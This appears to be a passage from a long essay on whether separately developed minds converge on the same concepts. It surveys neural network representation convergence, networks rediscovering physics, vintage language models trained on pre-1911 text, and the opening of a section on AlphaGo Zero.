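Mādhava and the Europeans shared some Greek trigonometry, Indian numerals and an interest in circles, but not teachers or recent books. P(M | S) is therefore lower than for Newton and Leibniz. Shared conditions may have affected whether anyone looked for the formula, but they can't affect whether it is true, as with the definitions of computation. For bird names, P(M | S) is fairly high for groups that look alike to any human. It is lower for Mayr's nearly complete list, since people could hardly make 136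 matching divisions through shared eyesight alone if the birds varied as smoothly as the shapes in the experiment. Navigators everywhere share the sea, the stars and the geometry of moving objects.

Kerala and Europe arrived at identical formulas for π, but Kerala had no general concept of the calculus to match Europe's. Folk and scientific names agree well for bird species, less well for plants and badly for mushrooms. Navigators using charts and those using *etak* reach the same answers through different concepts.

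Workable alternatives existed in all three areas. Kerala's astronomers calculated accurately without a general calculus, the Itza' can predict much from a category that includes both bats and birds, and Micronesian navigators reached their islands without charts. None of these conflicts with the scientific account, so none is a rival in Trizio's sense. Like infinitesimals, they are evidence against the view that the world allows only one useful set of concepts. But all these people were human, so even their agreements are weak evidence of what a different kind of mind would find.

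## Whether separately trained neural networks represent things alike

Artificial neural networks don't have human eyes or brains, so agreement among them, unlike agreement among human traditions, could show that similar concepts can arise without shared human biology. A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers, which are its representation of that input. Training adjusts the network until these numbers are useful for some task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word.

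If two separately trained networks represent things alike, it may be because they learned about the same world, or because people built them in similar ways and trained them on much the same data.

### Counting shared neighbours

To compare two networks, researchers ask whether inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other. Comparing the networks' lists of numbers entry by entry isn't useful, because the lists may differ in length and the 17th number in one has no particular connection with the 17th in the other.

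Suppose one network has learned only from pictures and another only from text. Researchers give the first one photographs of a cat, a dog and a kennel, and give the second one captions for the same photographs. They then measure the distances between the representations:

| Pair | Picture network | Text network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 3 |
| Dog and kennel | 4 | 2 |
| Cat and kennel | 4.5 | 4 |

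In both networks, the dog is the nearest neighbour of both the cat and the kennel. But the dog's nearest neighbour is the cat in the picture network and the kennel in the text network. The networks agree on two of the three nearest neighbours, so the score is 2/3, or 0.67. Even unrelated networks would score 0.5 on average, because each input has only two possible neighbours.

Real tests use many inputs (n) and several neighbours for each (k). If A(i) and B(i) are the sets of neighbours of input i in the two networks, then:

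score = (1/nk) × Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)|

The sum counts the shared neighbours of every input. Unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is just under 0.01 for n = 1,024 inputs and k = 10 neighbours.

Neighbour overlap is a local measure, so the score would stay the same if the kennel were ten times further from both animals in the picture network. Global measures use every distance. A common one, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two networks' complete tables of similarities.

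### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects, which the paper compares to pictures and text. The idea is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it concerns measurable patterns inside networks.

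The team at MIT first compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training task and data. Models that did well on more tasks in a standard set had more neighbours in common, while the weak models differed from one another in many ways. The team then compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

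In 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi used a simple learned connection to join the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another. The combined network worked well, even though the two original networks had learned from different collections of photographs.

Huh and colleagues suggested three reasons for convergence. The more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations work well for all of them. Larger networks can come closer to the best representation, if there is one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions.

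They also gave a mathematical argument about an idealised world made up of separate events. In it, a network learns which observations tend to occur close together in time. With enough data, its best representation satisfies:

similarity of a and b = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant

If a and b occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 4 plus the constant. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, the probabilities are the same for pictures as for text, so a network that learns from either must arrive at the same similarities. As a partial test, the team worked out which colours tend to occur together, separately for photographs and for text. Both gave roughly the same arrangement of colours, and it was close to the one people perceive.

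Huh and colleagues acknowledged that the real world doesn't meet this condition. A photograph can have many captions, and it is hard to imagine a picture that conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". The proof also assumes a particular kind of training, so even in the idealised world it shows only that learners trained that way must agree.

### What remains after correction

A group at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, doubted that the scores meant what they seemed to. Maria Brbić explains in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) that they began by asking why two random, untrained networks should score above zero. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić replaced the representations with random numbers as a preliminary check, and CKA still reported some similarity.

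This chance similarity grows with the length of the lists relative to the number of inputs. Larger models usually have longer lists, so they can look more alike even if they have nothing in common. They also have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more opportunities to produce a close match by chance.

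To correct for both effects, the group shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their photographs and recalculated the score many times. They took as a threshold the level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, and then rescaled:

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Anything below the threshold counts as zero. An observed score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4, for example, becomes 0.1/0.6, or 0.17.

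Gröger and colleagues' main test applied this correction to 204 pairs of real vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a pair's CKA score and its language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that better models are increasingly similar in which inputs they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them. They called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, because Aristotle was interested in relations between things. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, since networks that have the same distances between all inputs must also have the same neighbours.

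In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned the neighbour result. With only 1,024 inputs, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a much larger collection, a vision model can find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their neighbours don't match even though both choices are sensible.

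When the team increased the collection to 15 million inputs, the score for pictures and text, measured on ten neighbours, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Chance alone would give a score below 0.000001, so some agreement remained, but most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the team had failed to remove. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the larger number of inputs does not fully explain the fall. The score for pictures and text held steady when the team kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection's size. Vision and language models thus agree on broad groups, such as cars, but arrange the items within each group differently.

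Missing detail in the captions explains only part of this. The match improved as captions lengthened to about 100 to 250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between two vision models. Huh and colleagues had reported that the match rose as language models got better, but among 55 language models, the newer ones that were best at reasoning did not continue this trend. Koepke and colleagues compared the two kinds of model to animals that live in different perceptual worlds, such as a tick that senses warmth and a bat that hears echoes.

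The dispute is partly about measurement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates relations between inputs from the distances between them. It finds that networks agree across the whole collection of inputs when compared by their minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the shortest set of links that connects every input. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that about 88% of the links two networks shared were between nearest neighbours, so comparing trees adds little to measuring neighbour overlap.

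Shi and colleagues also found that the EPFL correction can itself remove a trend. The threshold for a best match depends on the layer with the highest chance similarity, and in some model families that similarity rises with model size as fast as the score does. When they chose the layers in advance, the corrected CKA trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They concluded that whether models converge globally "remains open".

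In one family of language models, the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap with vision models was 0.84. Scaling the numbers differently before the comparison changed it to −0.92. A trend that can reverse like this is poor evidence that larger models are approaching a single description of the world. The agreement on broad categories seems much more secure.

### Models of molecules and materials

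Scientific models may offer a better test, since atoms don't depend on how people describe them. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take in strings of letters, such as CCO for ethanol, and others take in the positions of atoms.

On small molecules, some models that used strings resembled models that used atomic positions more closely than any language model in the MIT study resembled a vision model. One reason is that a string specifies which atoms are bonded to which, and that is most of the information about a small molecule in its usual shape. A string and a set of atomic positions therefore come closer than a caption and a photograph to meeting the one-to-one condition in the MIT argument. Among models of materials, those that predicted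 energy more accurately also resembled the most accurate model more closely.

Kakar's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports a related result. Researchers at Imperial College London described each atom's surroundings by their similarity to a fixed set of reference examples. This let them place seven separately developed models in one shared space, where all seven showed the same trends from the periodic table.

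But Edamadaka and colleagues also found that a model's training data influenced its representations more than its design did. Two MACE models with very similar designs, one trained on small molecules and the other on materials, had very different representations. If the structure of matter alone determined the representations, the difference in training data should have mattered less.

Another reason for caution is that networks can evidently agree because they all miss the same distinctions. When the team tested models of materials on molecules unlike those in their training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. By global measures, the models were more alike on these molecules than on familiar materials.

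Many of these models had also learned to predict forces and energies from simulations, which are built on physics that humans worked out. Their agreement is good evidence that different designs can learn the same regularities from such data, but weaker evidence that a learner without those simulations would describe matter the same way.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that models that predict how a visual scene will change converge on similar representations, but within limits that depend on their architecture.

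### Shared data and shared methods

The main rival explanation is that the networks had too much in common from the start. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and most captions are people's descriptions of what they notice in pictures. Huh and colleagues also suggested that researchers may prefer systems that resemble human thought and designs that suit the available computer chips. Networks might then converge even if different kinds of intelligence were possible.

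Shi and colleagues showed that a training method can make networks represent things alike. They used linear autoencoders, very simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Such a network can stretch its internal numbers in one direction and undo the stretch in the last step, so many different representations give the same output. With ordinary training from different random starting points, none of 500 pairs of networks had closely matching neighbours or distances, even with unlimited data. With weight decay, a common technique that penalises large values in a network's settings, the networks reliably agreed once there was enough data.

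In this case the data and the task allowed many equally good representations, and the training method selected one. The result does not fully hold for larger networks. In some image networks, neighbours agreed even without weight decay, contrary to the team's prediction.

Shared conditions can also make models produce similar ideas. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, tested 12 leading language models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. They gave each model 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 on biology, and asked it ten times per paper for new hypotheses that would extend the paper. They converted each answer into a vector and measured how similar the vectors were, with a score of 1 for vectors that point in exactly the same direction.

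| | Materials | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of answers from one model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity of answers across providers | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Effective number of different hypotheses in ten answers from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| The same, with one answer from each of ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |

Asking ten models instead of one therefore added less than one new hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues suggested that the models gave similar answers because they had learned from the same scientific literature and because later training had pushed them towards answers that human raters preferred. The experiment can't separate these causes, and some of the similarity must come from all the models responding to the same paper. The similarity doesn't show that only three hypotheses per paper are possible. Models from separate companies can give similar answers because they had similar training,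 just as scientists can because they had a similar education.

An AI system and human researchers have also arrived at much the same idea separately. The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI, Oxford and the University of British Columbia, used language models to generate hundreds of research papers in a week. One paper proposed a way to study grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples later, quite suddenly, becomes able to handle new ones. It suggested tracking how far the network's description could be compressed as it learned. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that human researchers independently published effectively the same idea months later, in more depth and with better execution.

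Jeff Clune, one of the AI Scientist's creators, suggested that both had drawn on the same existing knowledge. This seems right, and it makes the case weak evidence of anything deeper. The language models had learned from human research, so P(M | S) is high. A system that produces hundreds of papers also has many chances to match later work, and people are more likely to notice a paper that matches than the ones that don't.

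### Comparisons with people

Networks can resemble people internally and still make different choices. *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (Li, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 networks with macaques, American adults and children, and the Tsimane, an indigenous people of Bolivia. Participants chose which picture went with a sample in tasks about similarity of meaning, the regularity of shapes and relations between objects. As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' choices, like the monkeys', moved further from those of human adults. But the networks' representations shared some structure with those of every human group. How closely a network matched people depended on its design, size and training, and on whether it had learned from language.

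*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a prediction about brains from the Platonic hypothesis. If brains and networks are approaching the same representation of reality, whatever brings networks closer to it should also make them more like brains. In language models, though, such a result would be hard to interpret, because they learn from text that people wrote.

Another problem is telling what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the usual similarity scores can't determine this, because they measure only which things vary together. For example, one network might respond to dogs and another to any furry animal on grass. If every furry animal in the test pictures is a dog on grass, the two networks will look the same.

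In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too slight for people to notice can make a network mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. They found these changes by calculating which adjustments to the pixels would most push the network towards the wrong label. Other networks, including some trained on different photographs, also mislabelled many of the altered ones. Networks can therefore share sensitivities that people lack, so networks that agree with each other may still disagree with people.

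In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan tried to bring networks closer to human vision by training them on several resolutions of each picture at once. Attackers could often change such a network's answer only by adding features that people could recognise as belonging to the new category. Other researchers soon defeated this defence with stronger attacks, so the training seems to have brought networks only somewhat closer to human vision.

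### The three questions

Most of these networks shared human-made data and had similar designs and training methods, so P(M | S) is high for broad categories such as cars and animals, which people had already separated in their captions. It is somewhat lower when one network learns from pictures and another from text, or one from strings and another from atomic positions, because the inputs are less alike. All of these networks depended on human science more than their unfamiliar structure might suggest.

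Separately trained neural networks agree best on broad categories and on which inputs are closest to each other. It is uncertain whether they also agree on how far apart inputs are, and picture and text models arrange the members of a category differently. Even if their representations matched closely, that would not establish that the networks had the same concepts, because a concept also has to guide predictions about new cases, and the networks' predictions can differ from ours, as they do for misleading pictures.

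Networks can succeed with different representations. Autoencoders with different internal distances can reconstruct their inputs equally well, and vision and language models both work although their representations differ in fine structure. These alternatives don't make conflicting claims about the world, so they are more like infinitesimals and limits in calculus than like rival sciences. Hasok Chang's proposal suggests a stronger test, which is to train networks to do well at many tasks while penalising them for resembling existing ones. If even those networks ended up with the familiar categories, shared habits would be a much less plausible explanation for the agreement.

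## Whether machines rediscover human physics

Two networks can represent things in similar ways without having the concepts people would use to explain those things. Physics allows a more direct test, because researchers know which human concepts to look for, such as force and energy. Researchers have looked for these concepts in networks that learn from measurements or video, and in language models trained only on text written before a discovery.

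### Orbits without gravity

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also makes apples fall. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler also arrives at Newton's law:

1. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals.
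2. They trained a transformer, the design behind most language models, to predict the next position. It had 109 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
3. They trained it further on examples of the true force between a planet and its sun, then had it predict the force in other cases.
4. A separate program searched for the formula that best linked the predicted forces to the two masses (m₁ and m₂) and the distance between them (r).

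The network was excellent at step 2. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a guess that the planet had not moved. But its forces were poor, and the program found a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems. Four of them were short enough to compare easily with Newton's:

| Source | The force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton | m₁m₂/r² |
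| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these four wrong formulas don't even depend on distance. They are probably what a search for formulas produces when the predictions follow no simple law, rather than rival theories of gravity.

Vafa and colleagues showed that the task was possible by testing a very simple method. It was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and it estimated each force from the two most similar known cases. From these estimates, the program recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

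A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so a network that sees only orbits can hardly learn it. The team reduced this problem by revealing two true forces from every test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but the formula was still wrong, with a force that fell off exponentially with distance.

A better explanation may be that the network didn't need gravity to predict the orbits. The team left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse, which Kepler's geometry is enough to predict. The team found something similar in networks trained on moves from the board game Othello. After further training to reconstruct the board, these networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the right one. The networks had kept the distinctions that mattered for predicting moves but lost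 some others.

The orbit network had no physics built into its design, though people had generated its data with Newton's laws and reduced each planet to a point with two coordinates. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 network that recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built in his laws of motion. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) says it is still unclear why the orbit network failed and looks for the explanation in such built-in assumptions.

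The team also ran a small test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data certainly included Newton's law. Each received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the size of the force for ten of them, but no hint that these numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining positions were poor. All three models are much less capable than those of late 2026, so this result may be out of date.

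### Hamiltonian and Lagrangian networks

Physicists can use Newton's laws to calculate how a system moves, or they can calculate it from a single quantity, typically the Hamiltonian or the Lagrangian. The Hamiltonian is usually the total energy, kinetic plus potential (H = T + V). The Lagrangian is usually kinetic minus potential energy (L = T − V). Each has its own rule for finding the acceleration.

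For a weight on a spring, with position x, velocity v, and both mass and stiffness equal to 1, T is ½v² and V is ½x²:

- The Hamiltonian rule takes the slope of H with respect to x and reverses its sign, which gives −x.
- The Lagrangian rule here takes the slope of L with respect to x, which is −x, and divides it by the second derivative of L with respect to v, which is 1. This also gives −x.

When the weight is at 0.5, both rules therefore give an acceleration of −0.5.

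Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, designed a network that could learn either of these descriptions or something else. It learned a separate quantity S for each system and a single rule, shared by all systems, for turning S into acceleration. The rule was a weighted sum of 172 possible terms that the team had built from position, velocity and the derivatives of S. The team trained many copies of the network from different random starting points, first on the spring, then adding a pendulum, a body under gravity, a spring that obeys relativity, and two invented systems.

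When the spring was the only system, one copy used 42 of the 172 terms. As more systems were added, a copy that the team followed closely came to rely on six or seven terms for all of them. Other copies failed when a new system was added, because their rules had worked only for the earlier ones. This fits Huh and colleagues' suggestion that as the number of tasks grows, fewer representations work well for all of them.

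On the two simplest systems, more than 90% of the copies learned an S that resembled the Hamiltonian. When the harder systems arrived, most switched to something like the Lagrangian. The team then measured how well the terms that the networks used could reproduce each kind of calculation, where 1 is a perfect fit:

| System | Lagrangian fit | Hamiltonian fit |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic spring | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
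| First invented system | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Second invented system | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Double pendulum | 0.97 | 0.73 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that two AI scientists agree. They also compared 50 copies on each system and found that the main pattern in the copies' active terms was usually almost the same. But the terms in any accurate copy have to add up to the correct acceleration, so some of this similarity would appear even if the copies had different theories.

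The set-up also contained a lot of human physics. Every copy had the same design, which assumed that one quantity and its derivatives explain motion, as both human descriptions do. The team also supplied velocities, which the Lagrangian rule can use directly. The Hamiltonian rule needs momentum, which differs from velocity in the relativistic systems. This can't fully explain the switch, because the switch began with the body under gravity, for which velocity and momentum were equal in the team's units. Still, P(M | S) is high. The experiment shows which of two human descriptions suits a network that can easily express both, but gives little evidence about what a network with a different design would find.

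### Variables for a pendulum

An earlier Columbia University project, described in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021) and published in a journal in 2022, built in much less and worked from raw video. One network learned to predict the next frames, and the researchers estimated how many independent numbers it needed to do so. A second network then had to describe each moment with exactly that many numbers.

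The method found four variables for a double pendulum, in which one rigid arm hangs from another. Physicists also use four: the angle of each arm and the speed at which each angle changes. If one of the arms can stretch, physicists add its length and the rate at which it stretches, and the method again found the same total, six.

Two of the four variables seemed to correspond loosely to the angles of the arms, but the researchers could not match the other two to any familiar quantity.

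A single pendulum can be described by its angle a and angular speed b, or instead by p = a + b and q = a − b. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, then p is 0.4 and q is 0.2, and (p + q)/2 gives back a while (p − q)/2 gives back b. The new pair predicts the motion equally well, though few people would think of it. Endless other pairs would also work, many of them far more complicated, but no smooth description of the pendulum can use fewer than two numbers.

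Later work brought the variables closer to human ones by adding requirements beyond prediction. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) found that the variables were highly disorganised unless the researchers required them to change smoothly over time. In *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024), one learned variable for a single pendulum fell steadily as the arm's angle rose. The method estimated 4.02 variables for the double pendulum, compared with 3.52 for the original method. The paper cautions that its variables don't correspond directly to the standard ones, because a system's state variables are not unique.

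The physics of a pendulum thus seems to determine how many variables are needed to describe it, but not which ones. Human physicists prefer angles and speeds partly because they are easy to see and measure and also work for many other objects. These advantages don't affect a network that learns from a single pendulum.

### Models that stop at a date

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a test for general AI, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily. Researchers would train a language model on what people knew up to 1911, then see whether it could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) also proposes judging AI systems by whether they can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

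A vintage language model is trained only on text from before a chosen date. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained one, Machina Mirabilis, to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. The model had 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from before 1900.

He described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of the model's answers was that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in packets of energy. But Newton had already suggested that light consists of particles, so the answer could have been adapted from text in the model's training data. The model produced no equivalent of Einstein's rule that a packet's energy depends on the light's frequency.

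For gravity, Hla gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed lift who can't tell whether gravity is pulling them down or the lift is accelerating upwards. The model sometimes suggested that gravity and acceleration are equivalent on a small scale, but the thought experiment already contains most of that idea. 张 reports that most of the model's attempts failed and that it mainly imitated the language of old physics without understanding how the phenomena were related.

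Even its partial successes were not entirely independent, because Hla used modern language models to help tune it and to score its answers. Those models were trained on text that includes Einstein's conclusions, so they can favour answers that lead towards them.

Hla's later model, *GPT-1905*, is about the same size but was trained on about 40 billion tokens and has a cutoff five years later. Its training data could include Max Planck's early work on radiation but nothing on relativity. Other vintage models include TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model with 1913 in its name, and a small model that Constantin (2026) built for about $80 and described in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*.

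*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. In April 2026, talkie was the largest such model its makers knew of. They measured how well it predicted descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. Its predictions were worse for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s.

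They also tested whether it could write programs in Python, a modern programming language, after seeing a few examples. It solved only very simple problems. In its best answer, it was given a function that encoded a message by shifting letters, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. This required the idea of an inverse, which was common in mathematics long before 1931.

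But talkie also correctly identified Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and named several of his laws. Some later text had evidently got past the filters. Old documents often have the wrong date, and a reprint can include a modern introduction. 张 reports that the model could even answer some questions about the 1950s. If a model like this produced general relativity, researchers would first have to rule out that its training data described the theory.

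Failure is also hard to interpret, because these models are small. When Levine and colleagues trained an otherwise identical model on modern web pages, it did better on standard tests than the model trained on old text, even when they left out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. Poor scanning of old books may explain part of the gap. In April they were training a model comparable to GPT-3 (2020) and thought over a trillion tokens of old text might be available. That could be enough to train one comparable to the first ChatGPT, which is far behind the models of late 2026.

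### Whether a language model can leap

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that more text would not be enough. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a general rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something surprising. He grants that language models are good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but argues that they can't make the leap to new axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory.

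Zahavy's example is general relativity. Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on. Mercury's orbit differed slightly from the theory's predictions, but astronomers could blame an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would therefore have had almost nothing to correct, and might have just added the planet. Zahavy also cites the orbit study as evidence that such systems can learn shortcuts.

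Zahavy thinks a modern model might have derived Einstein's equations from the right assumptions, and might even have avoided an error that delayed Einstein by two years. But he thinks it could not have found the main assumption, that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Einstein reached it by imagining what a falling person would feel, and language models have no such physical experience. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes a world model, a simulated environment in which an AI system can act and see what happens.

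Several replies question whether the leap needs a body. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point out that Planck did not imagine any physical sensation when he proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in fixed amounts. They say he proposed it because classical physics predicted that a hot object would radiate infinite energy. His motive may have been different, since he already had a formula that fitted the measurements and wanted to explain why it worked. The problem was mathematical in either case, so his proposal is a good counterexample to the claim that every leap needs a body.

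Their own explanation is less convincing. They argue that a system will abandon a basic rule only if its errors carry a growing physical penalty. Their evidence is that the uncertainty in language models' outputs hardly changed as tasks became harder and accuracy fell from 100% to 17%. This shows that the models were bad at detecting their mistakes, but it doesn't show that they were unable to invent a new rule.

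Balani and Panda describe two other replies. Michael Farmer argues that some leaps need no physical interaction because they consist of recognising that two known structures are the same, as when Einstein equated inertial and gravitational mass. Yong Zheng-Xin notes that Richard Feynman later found another route to general relativity. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum theory and treated gravity as the effect of a particle, the graviton. He reached Einstein's equations mostly by deduction, without starting from curved space.

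Feynman's route gives some support to inevitabilism about the equations, though he knew which equations he was aiming for. It also shows that the equations don't require Einstein's picture of gravity, much as Schrödinger's equation doesn't require the Copenhagen interpretation. The route would not have helped a model trained up to 1911, because quantum field theory did not exist yet.

Experiments have tested only part of Zahavy's claim. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides the leap into four steps and tests the first two, which are dropping the usual answer when the stated constraints rule it out and then finding a correct one. Several models could do both. But people had supplied the constraints, while Einstein had to decide for himself which constraints a theory of gravity should satisfy.

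*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls the limit debatable, because laboratory experiments have confirmed some predictions of Google's Co-Scientist system. Vafa's co-author Sendhil Mullainathan, whom 张 quotes, saw "genuine conceptual progress" in an AI system's disproof of a Paul Erdős conjecture in May 2026, though the disproof still combined existing ideas. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) lists AI discoveries in physics by type, with examples of new solutions and new equations but only a question mark for new mathematical frameworks.

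Zahavy seems right that measurements alone would not have led to general relativity, but this does not rule out a language model reaching the theory. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with special relativity, and Zahavy accepts that a model could notice such a conflict. Whether it could choose the right way to resolve the conflict remains open, and arguments about the models of January 2026 cannot settle that for later ones.

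### Why old text is weaker evidence

If a future model passed the 1911 test with no leaked knowledge of later physics, its reasoning would be impressive. But the result would be weaker evidence that independent minds arrive at the same concepts than if a model had made the same discovery from raw data.

Besides observations, text from before 1911 contains the concepts of mass, field and energy, Einstein's special relativity and the mathematics of curved spaces. It also contains the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, which Einstein published in 1907, so passing the test would not show that a model could make the leap that Zahavy describes. The model would also have read which problems physicists thought were important.

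A machine trained on human physics would be in a position like David Hilbert's in November 1915, when he was racing Einstein to the final equations of general relativity. Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture on the subject that summer, so a match between their results is weak evidence that different minds arrive at the same concepts.

A network given only raw measurements would share much less with Einstein than a vintage model does, so P(M | S) should be much lower for it, provided that nobody has built the answer into it. If P(M | S) were 50% for the vintage model and 2% for the network, the model's success would favour by 2 to 1 the view that the world forces Einstein's equations, while the network's success would favour it by 50 to 1.

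Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, provides direct evidence that human text biases models towards human physics. Zhang described imaginary worlds in everyday language to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration, so an object moves only while something pushes it. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, and the hardest, Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics. The models had to find the rules, state them precisely and predict new cases.

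The models passed 6 of 15 trials in each of the first two worlds and none of 15 in Decay World. In Decay World, they nearly always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they often got the ratio wrong because they reverted to the formulas of ordinary physics. If a model tends to revert to human physics even when the evidence contradicts it, its agreement with human physics elsewhere is weak evidence that the world's behavior required that agreement.

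### The three questions

The networks that learned from measurements had less in common with human physicists than vintage models do, but how much they had in common varied. The pendulum networks received raw video, while the orbit network received coordinates from a Newtonian simulation. Fu and colleagues' networks were almost certain to arrive at something like human mechanics. Vintage models learn human language and most of the concepts in it, so P(M | S) is high for anything that scientists of the time were close to finding.

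The orbit network matched human predictions but did not contain a law of gravity. Fu and colleagues' networks mostly agreed with one another and with one of two human descriptions. For the pendulum, the number of variables matched the number in human physics, but the variables themselves only partly matched. Hla's model produced fragments of Einstein's ideas without the theories that connect them.

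Workable alternatives exist for narrow tasks. A network can predict elliptical orbits without the concept of gravity, and a pendulum's motion with variables nobody would choose. But the orbit network failed when it had to predict forces, so it didn't match Newton's success. The pendulum variables contain the same information as angles and speeds, so they are compatible with human physics, just as the Hamiltonian and Lagrangian formulations are compatible with each other. None of these alternatives is a rival in Trizio's sense. The strongest test would be to train a network on raw measurements of many kinds of motion and require it to predict them all, since Newton's concepts are most useful when one law has to cover falling objects, tides and planets.

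## AI systems that surpass people in games and mathematics

A network that fails to rediscover Newton's laws may be too weak, but that explanation doesn't work for systems that outperform people. Programs have beaten the best human players at chess and Go for years, and in 2026 AI systems settled problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

These systems were also trained very differently. The best-known game programs learned without using any human games, while the systems that prove theorems are language models trained on a large part of human mathematics.

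### Go from random moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board wins. DeepMind's program AlphaGo began by imitating human games, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. A year later, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from the rules and random moves:

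1. A network looks at the position. It gives each possible move a probability, p, and forecasts the result with a number v, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
2. A search uses these numbers to explore 1,600 continuations and produces better probabilities, π.
3. The program picks a move using π and continues until the game ends with a result z, which is +1 or −1.
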